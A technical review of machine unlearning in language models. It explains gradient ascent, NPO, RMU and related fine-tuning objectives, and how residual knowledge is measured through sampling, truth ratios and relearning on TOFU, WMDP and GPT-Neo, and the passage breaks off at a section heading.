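# Residual knowledge after short unlearning runs in language models

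## How fine-tuning removes knowledge, and how the remainder is measured

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model already trained on it. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the target may be someone's private details, a copyrighted novel or hazardous technical knowledge. Part of the demand is legal. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), cites the right to erasure in European data-protection law and the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. A common technique is fine-tuning, a brief extra training run on a finished model, often only tens to hundreds of weight updates long. Afterwards the model usually recalls less of the target. It is harder to establish whether the model also retains less of it, and the answer depends heavily on how retention is measured.

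A language model is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training computes a prediction loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Each update then shifts the weights slightly to lower this loss. If many documents say an author was born in Tel Aviv, training raises the probability of "Tel Aviv" after many different phrasings of the fact. It does this through small changes to many weights, most of which also affect other predictions, so the fact can't be removed by deleting a single record, as it could be from a database.

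### The retrained reference

The clean way to remove the influence of a set of texts or question-answer pairs, called the forget set, is to discard the model and train a new one on everything else. This new model is the retrained reference. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning as exact when the procedure yields the same distribution of weights as retraining would, over the random choices involved in training. Matching the reference on a finite list of prompts does not meet that definition.

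Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model without the target data. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call even partial retraining prohibitively expensive at billions or trillions of weights. An older approach splits the training data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so that a deletion request affects only one of them, but the developer has to plan for this before training and store all the pieces. Researchers can get a reference model at lower cost by adding the target knowledge themselves through fine-tuning. The TOFU benchmark, for example, consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all of them, applies an unlearning method to remove some of the authors, and compares the result with a copy of the starting model fine-tuned only on the rest.

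The comparison matters because a model can score above zero on facts it never learned. For example, a model that never saw an author's biography may still name the right mother tongue if the question gives a birthplace. Residual knowledge therefore means what an unlearned model reveals beyond what the retrained reference reveals under the same test. The term also has narrower formal definitions. For image classifiers, *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) defines it as how often the unlearned model correctly labels slightly perturbed copies of a forgotten image, divided by how often the retrained model does. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) defines a version for language models, measured in bits, and reports values up to 0.45 after unlearning and about 0.002 after retraining.

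### What the run minimizes

Most fine-tuning methods lower a sum of two losses,

$$L(\theta) = L_f(\theta) + \lambda L_r(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The forget loss $L_f$ falls as the model's hold on the forget set weakens. The retain loss $L_r$ is usually the ordinary prediction loss on a retain set, texts that keep the model's other abilities intact, or else a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on those texts. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Xu and colleagues include an optional third term that penalizes distance from the starting weights, and they note that a finite run may stop before it converges. For short runs that is a serious qualification, because the formula describes a destination the run may never reach.

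The methods differ mainly in the forget loss:

- Gradient ascent raises the prediction loss on the forget set, which reverses ordinary training. With a retain loss added, it goes by the name gradient difference.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) is gradient ascent with a push that weakens as a text becomes less probable than it was under the original model.
- Replacement-label training teaches the model generic or false continuations in place of the target ones.
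- Refusal training teaches it to answer "I don't know".
- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal activity on forget texts toward a random direction.

Ren and colleagues sort these methods by intention. They class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal and the other three as suppression, which accepts that the model may still encode the target knowledge and restricts only how the model uses it. They add that many removal methods may in practice work like suppression. This is plausible because every loss in the list except RMU's depends only on the model's output probabilities, so a weight change that overrides an association can reduce the loss as much as one that dismantles it.

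### The training budget and how far the weights move

A run's training budget consists of the number of updates, the number of tokens in each update, and the learning rate, which scales every update. With a forget set of 400 question-answer pairs and batches of 32, one epoch (a full pass over the forget set) takes 13 updates, and five epochs take 65.

The budget caps how far the weights can travel. Write $\theta_0$ for the starting weights. Update number $t$ computes a vector $u_t$ from one batch and subtracts it, scaled by the learning rate $\eta_t$:

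$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t u_t.$$

After $T$ updates the total movement is $\theta_T - \theta_0 = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t u_t$. The length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the lengths, so

$$\|\theta_T - \theta_0\| \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t \|u_t\|.$$

The left-hand side is the weight displacement, which is at most $\eta G T$ after $T$ updates if the learning rate $\eta$ is constant and no update is larger than $G$ before scaling by $\eta$. Using few updates or a small learning rate therefore keeps the model near its starting weights. Common language-model optimizers rescale the gradient so that each update typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a usual choice for TOFU, 65 updates then move any one weight by roughly 0.00065 at most, in models where weights of a few hundredths are common.

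The ceiling on displacement depends on the product of the learning rate and the number of updates, so displacement alone cannot show whether a run had too few updates or updates that were too small. Changing one factor at a time can. If the remainder shrinks when the run continues at the same learning rate, there were too few updates. If it shrinks when the learning rate is raised and the number of updates stays fixed, the updates were too small. If it survives both changes, this suggests that the objective changed the model's answers without removing the knowledge behind them. More than one of these causes can affect the same run.

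The weights often move much less than the bound allows, because successive updates partly cancel when they point in different directions. But even a small overall movement can turn a right answer into a wrong one. To a first approximation, the change in an answer's log-probability is the sum, over all weights, of each weight's movement times the slope of the log-probability with respect to that weight, so a billion tiny movements in a coordinated direction can add up to a large change.

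### One answer per question

The simplest test, and the weakest, is to ask the question once and read the reply. Benchmarks usually take the greedy answer, in which the model emits the most probable token at every step, so the same question always gets the same reply. Researchers often score it with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the reply and the correct answer, then divides its length by that of the correct answer. ROUGE-L is easy to compute, but a wrong reply can score high. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) shows a TOFU reply that gives an author's genre as fantasy instead of historical fiction, yet scores 0.8 because the rest of the sentence matches.

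A correct greedy answer is decent evidence that knowledge remains, after allowing for guessing. A wrong answer shows only that the model gave another token a higher probability, and the correct token may have dropped only from first place to second.

Paraphrased questions test whether unlearning extends beyond the wording used in training. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) includes them in its evaluation for this reason, along with a token-level test for verbatim memorization. If the model recalls the information when a question is reworded, the run had suppressed a response to particular words. A failure to recall it is evidence only about the wordings tested, and only about the single answer the model gave to each.

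### Many answers per question

Deployed chatbots usually sample each token at random according to its probability instead of decoding greedily, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. If a model states a forgotten fact in 2% of its samples, the chance that the fact appears at least once in 100 independent samples is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. If 100 samples never reveal the fact, a 95% confidence bound still allows a leak rate of about 3%.

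Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, applied confidence bounds of this kind to a Llama 2 model that had been trained to unlearn the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested that the unlearning had worked, but sampling still produced some correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the leak rate exceeded 10%, though the true rates may be lower. The method covers only a fixed set of prompts, as the paper acknowledges.

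Reisizadeh and colleagues went on to measure how leakage grows with the number of attempts. Their leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing answer among *k* samples. If an answer either reveals the fact or does not, and one sample reveals it with probability *p*, leak@k for that question is $1-(1-p)^k$, the formula from the example above. They drew 200 samples for every question and computed all values of *k* up to 128 from those. When *c* of *n* samples leak, the estimate is

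$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is one minus the share of possible *k*-sample subsets that contain no leak. Using all 200 samples gives a steadier figure than drawing *k* once. In 25 repeats for one method with different random seeds, the standard deviation at *k* = 128 was below 0.007.

The TOFU test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and 400 questions about 20 authors in the forget set. A separate classifier judged whether each reply implied the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with greedy decoding, followed by leak@k, also as a percentage, with sampling at full randomness.

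| Model | Greedy | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 34.3 | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Gradient difference | 29.5 | 26.1 | 65.3 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5 | 10.9 | 37.3 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 8.3 | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 |

NPO's 74.5% is about 12 points above the 62.2% reached by a model that never saw these authors. That model presumably scores so high because 128 tries at a genre or a nationality include many lucky guesses, and perhaps because the classifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. NPO's excess is real but much smaller than the headline figure. Greedy decoding had already shown a gap of nearly 11 points for NPO, so on this benchmark sampling adds less than the paper's subtitle ("Unlearning Does Not Make LLMs Forget Under Probabilistic Decoding") implies.

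BLUR-NPO, which treats forgetting and retention as nested optimization problems, scores close to the retrained reference under greedy decoding and below it under sampling. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat lower scores as better even below the reference, and their own method, RULE, reaches 4.1% at *k* = 128 by repeatedly sampling from the model and adding the leaked answers to the forget set. That is a good result if the aim is to keep the information secret. It is anomalous compared with the retrained reference, because a model can also be distinguished from one that never learned the right answer if it gives that answer far less often.

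Averages hide much of the difference between greedy decoding and sampling. For the NPO model, questions with wrong greedy answers leaked the correct answer in 10.7% of samples, while those with right greedy answers leaked it in only 62.4%. These shifts nearly cancel, so the overall leak rate is 19.0% with greedy decoding and 20.5% with sampling.

A fact that has gone from the greedy answer can still surface in a sample, often because only the first token of the fact has become unlikely. When asked the price of a driving test, £45.50, an unlearned model gave the digit 4 a probability of about 0.18 after the pound sign, but gave the last digit about 0.86 (averages from only two leaking samples). Sampling settings therefore affect leakage. Under top-p sampling, the model draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. At *p* = 0.2 that set is often a single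 token, and leakage on TOFU barely grew with *k* even at a high temperature, which flattens the probabilities.

Guessing is also a problem on individual questions. One question from MUSE-News, a benchmark built on BBC articles, asks which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. The retrained model gave the correct answer, 669, in the most revealing of 64 samples.

A flat leakage curve can mislead in the other direction. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that an NPO model stayed at 26% accuracy for every *k*, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its free-form answers were gibberish. When they added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it 94% of the time.

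### Probabilities and internal activity

An evaluator with access to the model's token scores can calculate the probability of a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. One calculation can detect a one-in-a-million answer that would take around a million samples to find. However, each calculation covers only one exact wording, and a fact can be worded in many ways.

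Token scores are especially informative for models that refuse to answer. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained to reply "I don't know" appeared to have lost private details. When the test limited its choices to tokens relevant to the attribute, as little as 3% of the information counted as forgotten. More counted as forgotten with NPO under that restriction, although a search that tracked several candidate answers at once still found traces. Forcing an answer makes the reference necessary again, because a model with no record of a patient will sometimes name the right one of the eight common blood types.

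Researchers can also look for residual knowledge in a model's internal activations. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) use a model trained only on the retain set to find the layers that encode the target knowledge, then score from 0 to 1 how much of it the unlearned model has lost in those layers. They compared 20 metrics on 150 unlearned models and found their own the most faithful and robust. This is encouraging, but the evidence is somewhat weaker because they were evaluating their own metric. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) recommends using internal audits alongside behavioural tests and warns against treating the audits as certificates of deletion.

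### Weights and relearning

Comparing the weights before and after the run doesn't require asking the model any questions. A very small change is a warning sign, because rounding the weights to fewer bits can undo it. A large change is weaker evidence of removal than it seems. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) objects that total distance measures only the size of a change, when what matters is whether the change falls on the weights that carry the target knowledge and spares those that carry everything else. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) sorts 12 methods by the internal change they cause, in categories ranging from "no-op" to "globally destructive". Both extremes can look like forgetting when judged by the model's answers. In the "no-op" case, this is because a slight change may be enough to flip an answer.

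The strongest test in common use is relearning, which means training the unlearned model further and measuring how quickly the target knowledge returns. It can expose knowledge that every test that leaves the weights unchanged misses. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent lowered a six-billion-weight model's score on the forget set from 78.90 to 0.00. Relearning brought the score back to 78.21 after four milder recovery methods had failed.

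Relearning is also the test most likely to introduce the knowledge it is meant to detect, since training on the target would teach it to any model. One safeguard is to relearn on related texts that omit the facts under test. Another is to give the retrained reference the same training. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, re-exposes the unlearned model and a retain-only reference to the same target data under a matched training budget, and *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) likewise compares relearning speed against full retraining. If the unlearned model relearns faster than the reference, that indicates it retained some of the knowledge. Slow relearning is harder to interpret, because a badly damaged model also learns slowly. *Distance Is Not Enough* therefore does not count a model as robust once its general abilities have collapsed,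 however little of the target it recovers.

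## Fictitious authors: how the loss function sets the number of updates needed

The training budget limits how far the weights can move, and within that limit the forget loss determines how strongly each update affects each fact. Two runs of equal length can therefore leave very different amounts of knowledge behind. TOFU is useful for comparing losses because its invented authors were absent from every model's pretraining data, so a model retrained without the facts to be forgotten is a valid reference for a model that never learned them.

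### The benchmark and its budget

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs for each fictitious author. They fixed attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance because, in an earlier draft, most authors were born between 1970 and 1980 and most book titles contained words like "echoes" and "tides". A model could have guessed much about such authors without any training on them.

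Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-weight model from Meta, on all 4,000 pairs raised its ROUGE score from 0.36 to 0.98. A model can score 0.36 from the wording of the questions alone, so an unlearned model that scores far below that has lost other abilities besides its knowledge of the facts.

The three standard forget sets cover 2, 10 or 20 authors, which makes 40, 200 or 400 question-answer pairs. Maini and colleagues require the cost of unlearning to grow in proportion to the forget set, since a developer cannot spend heavily on one person's deletion request. Their own runs use five epochs in batches of 32, which takes 10, 35 and 65 updates, counting incomplete last batches. They chose a learning rate of 0.00001 after finding that a rate ten times lower hardly changed the weights. In runs this short, a tenfold cut in the learning rate therefore makes the updates too small for unlearning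 to succeed.

### The forget-quality test

Maini and colleagues measure forgetting by how well a statistical test separates the unlearned model from the reference. For each question $q$, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the right answer and five wrong answers $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_5$ in the same template, for example with "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction". The truth ratio compares their probabilities:

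$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens in answer $a$, and the exponents correct for answer length. A ratio well below 1 means that the model favours the right answer. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording used in training.

Each model yields one ratio per forget question. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the widest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two models' ratios and converts it to a p-value, which is the forget quality. A value above 0.05 counts as a pass, meaning that the test found no clear difference between the unlearned model and the reference. Unlike a leak rate, this score also falls when the unlearned model gives the right answer too little probability.

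The score depends on the number of questions, so scores for forget sets of different sizes are not comparable. With few questions, the test can miss a large difference. Under its formula, two models can pass with a gap of up to 0.30 on 40 questions, but only about 0.10 on 400. Before any unlearning, the fully fine-tuned Llama model scores 0.0005 on the 1% set and roughly $10^{-19}$ on the 10% set.

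A low score does not prove that knowledge remains, either. The original Llama model had no TOFU training, and so had no knowledge of the fictitious authors, but it failed the test with scores of 0.003 on the 10% set and 0.03 on the 5% set. This is presumably because the reference model had learned the style of TOFU's answers from the other 180 or 190 authors. Maini and colleagues also warn that a model producing gibberish may pass, because it can give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities. Such a pass is far from guaranteed (a model with random weights scored about $10^{-19}$), but the risk is why they report forget quality alongside model utility, which combines nine scores for the retained authors, real authors and general world facts.

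### Gradient ascent and NPO over the course of training

None of the four methods in the original paper succeeded on the smallest forget set (1%). Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent, gradient difference, refusal training, and a version of gradient ascent that penalizes departures from the original model's predictions on the retain set. On Llama-2-7B, forget quality never exceeded 0.01. On Phi-1.5, a smaller model from Microsoft, no method exceeded 0.05, even with ten epochs instead of five.

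On the 5% set, several runs reached high forget quality, but the models lost much of their utility. Some produced gibberish after only two epochs, and one answered a question about an author's plans with a phrase that ended in "running running running". Knowledge further from the forgotten authors was damaged less. When gradient difference removed the 5% set from Llama-2-7B, answers about the retained authors deteriorated most, those about real authors less, and those about world facts hardly at all.

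Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tracked the same process more closely in *Negative Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced NPO. They used the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the same batch size and peak learning rate, trained for ten epochs and averaged results over five random seeds. On the 1% set, they tested the model after every update. Forget quality under gradient ascent peaked at the sixth update, out of at most 20, and then fell drastically. Adding a retain loss did not move the peak. On the two larger sets, forget quality under the same methods peaked below 0.05 and then fell by many orders of magnitude.

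The peak makes sense if gradient ascent brings the model close to the reference and then moves it past. At first the right answers lose their advantage over the wrong ones, which brings the truth ratios nearer to the reference's. Further updates make the right answers less likely than they would be in a model without the knowledge, and the test detects a difference again. A developer could stop at the peak, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when it occurred, and locating it requires the retrained reference that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary.

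NPO rose to a plateau within several epochs. On the 5% set, only NPO and its variants passed 0.05, and on the 10% set, only NPO with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's utility. With a heavier retain loss, it passed even when the forget set held 50% or 90% of the authors. The learning rate in these runs declined steadily after the first epoch, which may make NPO's plateau look flatter than it would at a constant rate. But the schedule can't explain the difference between the methods, because gradient ascent had the same schedule and collapsed.

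Zhang and colleagues compare the methods at the epoch where each had its best forget quality. This favors gradient ascent, whose forget quality peaked only briefly, but NPO still performed better.

### Two tokens and one logit difference

A model with only two possible next tokens is enough to reproduce the slow start and sudden collapse of gradient ascent. Let $z$ be the logit of the target token minus the logit of its competitor, where a logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The target's probability is then

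$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose $z$ is the only trainable weight, and training is continuous with a learning rate of one. Gradient ascent lowers $\log p$, whose slope with respect to $z$ is $1-p$. Replacement-label training instead raises the probability of the competitor, which means lowering $-\log(1-p)$, whose slope is $p$. The two methods therefore follow

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -(1-p) \quad\text{(gradient ascent)}, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = -p \quad\text{(replacement labels)}.$$

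When $p$ is close to 1, gradient ascent hardly moves $z$, because the prediction loss is almost flat there. At a probability of 0.99, raising the logit further in ordinary training barely lowers the loss, and gradient ascent follows the same slope in reverse. Replacement-label training has a large error at the same point, because the model gives the new label a probability of only 0.01.

Both equations have exact solutions. The time to move from $z_0$ down to $z_1$ is

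$$t_{\text{ascent}} = (z_0 - z_1) + (e^{z_0} - e^{z_1}), \qquad t_{\text{labels}} = (z_0 - z_1) + (e^{-z_1} - e^{-z_0}).$$

Since $e^{z}$ equals the odds $p/(1-p)$, the time gradient ascent needs to lower a confident prediction depends mostly on the starting odds. These odds are 99 to 1 at a probability of 0.99 and 9 to 1 at 0.9.

| Fall in the target's probability | Gradient ascent | Replacement labels |
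|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.9 | 92.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 to 0.5 | 10.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.01 | 5.6 | 102.6 |

Gradient ascent and replacement labels both take about 108 units of time to lower the target token's probability from 0.99 to 0.01. Gradient ascent takes about 103 units to reach 0.5, where the target stops being the most probable token, and only 5.6 for the rest. Replacement labels reach 0.5 after 5.6 units, and the remaining time only lowers the probability of an already unlikely token.

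Stopping gradient ascent early therefore leaves the most confidently held facts nearly unchanged. After 50 time units, a fact that began at a probability of 0.99 is still at 0.98, but one that began at 0.9 has fallen to about $10^{-17}$, far lower than in any model without the knowledge, so no single stopping time suits both. A fact that began at 0.999 would take about 1,000 units to reach 0.5.

Stopping replacement-label training early carries a different risk. The greedy answer changes quickly, but the target may still have a probability of several percent, which repeated sampling can expose. Training can also move quickly towards the wrong predictions. In a small synthetic classification task, Zhang and colleagues assigned new labels to the forget examples by coin flip. Of the methods they tested, only this one failed to come close to the retrained reference within 1,200 steps. Random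 labels pull every prediction towards 0.5, whatever the retrained model would predict.

### What carries over to real training

Facts in a language model share weights, so an update that lowers the probability of one author's birthplace also lowers the probabilities of similar authors' birthplaces. The updates that lower the first facts to fall can therefore also lower facts the model predicts confidently. Shared weights also help explain why a collapse on the forget set spreads to the retained authors.

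The optimizer also distorts the timing. TOFU runs use AdamW, a version of Adam, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If every fact in the batch is at 0.99 and every gradient is small, Adam scales them up to a step of normal size, and most of the 92-unit wait disappears. A token at 0.5 still has 50 times the influence of one at 0.99 in the same batch, so the less certain facts determine the direction of the update. The ratios in the table are therefore best read as a guide to which facts a given run will remove first, and only loosely as a count of steps.

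The TOFU curves are consistent with this account but don't test it closely. The peak at the sixth update and the collapse after it match the predicted shape, but the learning rate was also still rising during the first epoch, which would delay the start under any loss. Grouping the facts by starting probability would separate the two explanations, but neither paper does this.

### How NPO slows down

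NPO keeps the direction of gradient ascent and multiplies each text's contribution by a weight. Let $r$ be the text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The weight is

$$W = \frac{2r^{b}}{1+r^{b}},$$

where $b$ is a setting that controls how quickly the weight fades. At the start $r = 1$ and $W = 1$, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. In the two-token model its pull is $W(1-p)$. For a one-token answer that falls from 0.99 to 0.5 with $b = 0.1$, the weight only drops to 0.97, so NPO inherits the slow start almost unchanged.

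The difference appears later, as a text's log-probability falls. With $b = 0.1$, the value Zhang and colleagues used for two related methods, a drop of 50 from the original log-probability gives $r^{b} = e^{-5}$ and a weight of about 0.013. The table extends this calculation with the same $b$, assuming that gradient ascent lowers the log-probability by one per unit of time.

| Fall in log-probability | NPO weight | Time, gradient ascent | Time, NPO |
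|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 10 | 14 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 20 | 42 |
| 50 | 0.013 | 50 | 762 |

Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input feature. If the forget examples have little in common, gradient ascent moves the classifier's scores on them away from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. NPO never stops completely, but it slows so much that a run of ordinary length ends before the model breaks.

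NPO's drawback is that its gradients shrink late in the run. In the two versions of the synthetic classification task, the best stable learning rates found for NPO were 10 and 500 times higher than those for gradient ascent. Adam reduces the effect of the shrinking gradients but does not remove it. At its usual settings, Adam's running average covers around a thousand updates, so in a run of 65 the large early gradients remain in the average and the smaller later ones produce short steps.

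The weight depends on the probability of the whole text, so it can become very small while individual tokens are still fairly likely. If the log-probability of a 20-token answer has fallen by 50, the average fall is 2.5 per token, enough to bring a token from 0.99 down to about 0.08. The weight is then 0.013 and NPO has nearly stopped changing the model, although a token at 0.08 would still turn up in one sample out of twelve. The fall may also be uneven. If most of it came from tokens that carry only the phrasing, the one that carries the fact could be well above 0.08. For a one-word answer, by contrast, the weight reaches 0.013 only when the word is about $10^{22}$ times less likely than before.

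A retain loss probably helps here. Zhang and colleagues were surprised that raising its weight from 0 to 2 improved forget quality as well as utility. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the template of an answer while NPO removes the specific names and dates. At a weight of 5, forget quality fell, possibly because the retain loss had begun to outweigh the forget loss.

### Later runs on the same benchmark

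Later experiments mostly confirm that gradient ascent removes much of the target knowledge but also does a lot of damage to the model. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, a 2025 analysis of unlearning gradients, found on TOFU that gradient ascent affects the target data more strongly than NPO does. The fading weight would lead us to expect this, and a stronger effect alone doesn't make gradient ascent better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) trained for ten epochs and found that existing methods overshot the benchmark's own standard on the 5% and 10% sets, with ROUGE scores far below the retrained model's and mostly nonsensical answers.

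In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), gradient difference significantly reduced the utility of both Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B. Replacing its gradient-ascent term with an inverted hinge loss, which lowers the target's probability relative to that of its strongest competitor, largely preserved utility. In the two-token model, the pull of this loss is $2p(1-p)$. Like NPO's pull, it fades once the target has become unlikely, but it is also weak at the start. Lowering the target's probability from 0.99 to 0.5 takes 54 units, about half as long as with gradient ascent and ten times as long as with replacement labels.

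*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far and puts nine unlearning methods and three benchmarks into one code base. Earlier work had used different formulations of NPO for TOFU and MUSE, so published scores did not always refer to the same procedure. Among the eight methods it compared on ten metrics, the best was SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model and averages over the length of the text. The strength of SimNPO's updates therefore depends on how probable the text's tokens are now rather than on how far the probability of the whole text has fallen, so it no longer treats long and short answers unevenly.

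Dorna and colleagues note limitations in their ranking procedure, and their tests of the metrics give another reason for caution. They trained 30 models with the target knowledge and 30 without it, then checked how well each metric told the two groups apart. ROUGE ranked a model with the knowledge above one without it in 79% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A ranking built on such metrics can separate good methods from bad ones, but small differences between methods ranked next to each other mean little.

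All of these runs had a length fixed in advance. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) criticize this practice for wasting computation and requiring developers to save and evaluate many intermediate models. Their method, MASC, works on the logit gap between the target token and its most likely alternatives. They chose logits because a penalty on the probability itself has weak gradients when the target dominates, which is also what delays gradient ascent. A penalty proportional to the gap has a constant gradient, so in the two-token model it lowers the target's probability from 0.99 to 0.5 in 4.6 units.

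MASC stops automatically when the target's probability, measured against its leading alternatives, exceeds a threshold $\rho$ at no more than a chosen share of token positions. This guarantees that the model will rarely reproduce a long passage word for word. If $\rho = 0.5$ and 18 of a passage's 20 tokens are at or below the threshold, the probability of the exact passage is at most $0.5^{18}$, or about 4 in a million. The guarantee is much weaker for a fact that fits in one token, which could still appear in half of all samples. Di Gennaro and colleagues report results competitive with earlier methods on TOFU and MUSE in a fraction of the running time, so much of the usual running time may be unnecessary for those metrics.

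### Where a longer run would end up

A gradient difference run that stops too early would not converge to the retrained reference even if it continued. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) derived the models that several unlearning losses produce when training runs to completion. The retrained reference minimizes the loss on the retain set. Gradient difference minimizes that loss minus $\rho$ times the forget loss, where $\rho$ now stands for the strength of the forgetting term, so the two minima generally coincide only when $\rho$ is zero.

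In linear regression the distance between them has an exact formula. For a forget set of one example it reduces to

$$\text{unlearned prediction} - \text{retrained prediction} = \frac{s}{1-s}\,e,$$

where $e$ is the retrained model's own error on the example. The number $s$ equals $\rho$ times the example's leverage, which measures how distinctive the example is given the retain data, divided by the size of the full dataset. With $s = 0.5$, the unlearned model's error is twice that of the retrained model, and with $s = 0.9$ it is ten times as large. At $s = 1$ there is no longer a stable solution and the prediction runs away.

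Distinctive examples therefore overshoot the most. NPO's weight $W$ changes $s$ to $Ws$ in the formula. If $s = 0.9$ and the weight has faded to 0.5, the error is 1.8 times the retrained model's instead of ten times. That is a large improvement, but NPO still does not end at the retrained model. Pure gradient ascent does worst because its loss does not use the retain set, so its end point is unrelated to what the model would have learned from the retain data.

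These results describe the end of training in a simple model, and a short run on a language model stops well before that. But they do rule out one way of choosing the number of updates, which is to train until the forget loss equals the reference model's and assume that the two models then behave alike. Zhao and colleagues tried this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Even with the forget loss matched, the networks produced by different methods differed from one another, and from the retrained network, in their output probabilities and in how often they recognized the forgotten digit.

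### Disturbing activations instead of probabilities

Representation misdirection (RMU) avoids the flat start because its loss does not use the probability of an answer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *The WMDP Benchmark* to remove hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. An early version of the paper calls the method CUT. The benchmark contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions on these subjects.

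The method works on a model's hidden activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) defines it, RMU picks a random direction $u$ of length one and a constant $c$, then trains the model so that its activations on forget texts move towards the vector $cu$. A second term keeps the activations on retain texts close to those of the original model. The usual forget loss is the squared distance

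$$L_f = \|h - cu\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the activation at the chosen layer. Its slope is $2(h - cu)$, which is largest at the start and shrinks as the activation approaches its target. If training could move $h$ freely, half the distance would disappear in the same time for every text, whether the model had given the right answer a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. RMU also has a finite destination, unlike gradient ascent, so it has no built-in tendency to run away.

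The constant $c$ plays some of the role that confidence plays in gradient ascent. If $c$ is small compared with the activations, the target lies close to the origin whatever its direction, so choosing the direction at random adds little. Adaptive RMU, a later variant, therefore scales the target to the size of each text's original activation.

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) says that RMU disturbs a small window of layers, and criticizes it for disturbing all features there alike, including those that harmless knowledge also uses. The narrow window is also a concern because later layers receive scrambled input on forget topics and can produce wrong answers without any change to what they store. This is consistent with the survey by Ren and colleagues, which classifies RMU as suppression.

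Li and colleagues report that their method sharply reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions while mostly preserving general abilities, and that neither simple classifiers trained on the activations nor adversarial prompts recovered the knowledge. They had no retrained reference for comparison, because the models had learned the material in pretraining and nobody had trained copies without it. Lower accuracy counts as better on the benchmark, down to chance. A model that had never seen the hazardous texts would probably score somewhat above chance, since ordinary biology and computer science would let it eliminate some wrong options.

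## Memorized passages in GPT-Neo: updates needed at three model sizes

Text that a model memorized in pretraining has no retrained reference model, unlike TOFU's invented authors. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) applied gradient ascent to such text. They believed this was the first attempt to make a language model unlearn specific passages. They tested three model sizes and found that the larger models needed fewer updates.

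GPT-Neo is an open family of models pretrained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. The three sizes tested have 125 million (125M), 1.3 billion (1.3B) and 2.7 billion (2.7B) weights. The target passages came from a public set of 15,000 Pile excerpts, each 200 tokens long and known to be fairly easy to extract from a model. Each main run used 32 randomly drawn excerpts, and the published figures average five such draws. Unlearning used gradient ascent with no retain loss, at a constant learning rate of 0.00005.

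All 32 passages went into a single batch because smaller batches harmed the models' general abilities more. One epoch was therefore one update, computed from 6,400 tokens. A result such as 10.8 epochs means the five runs took 10 or 11 updates each, fewer than most of the TOFU runs.

### Two measures of recitation

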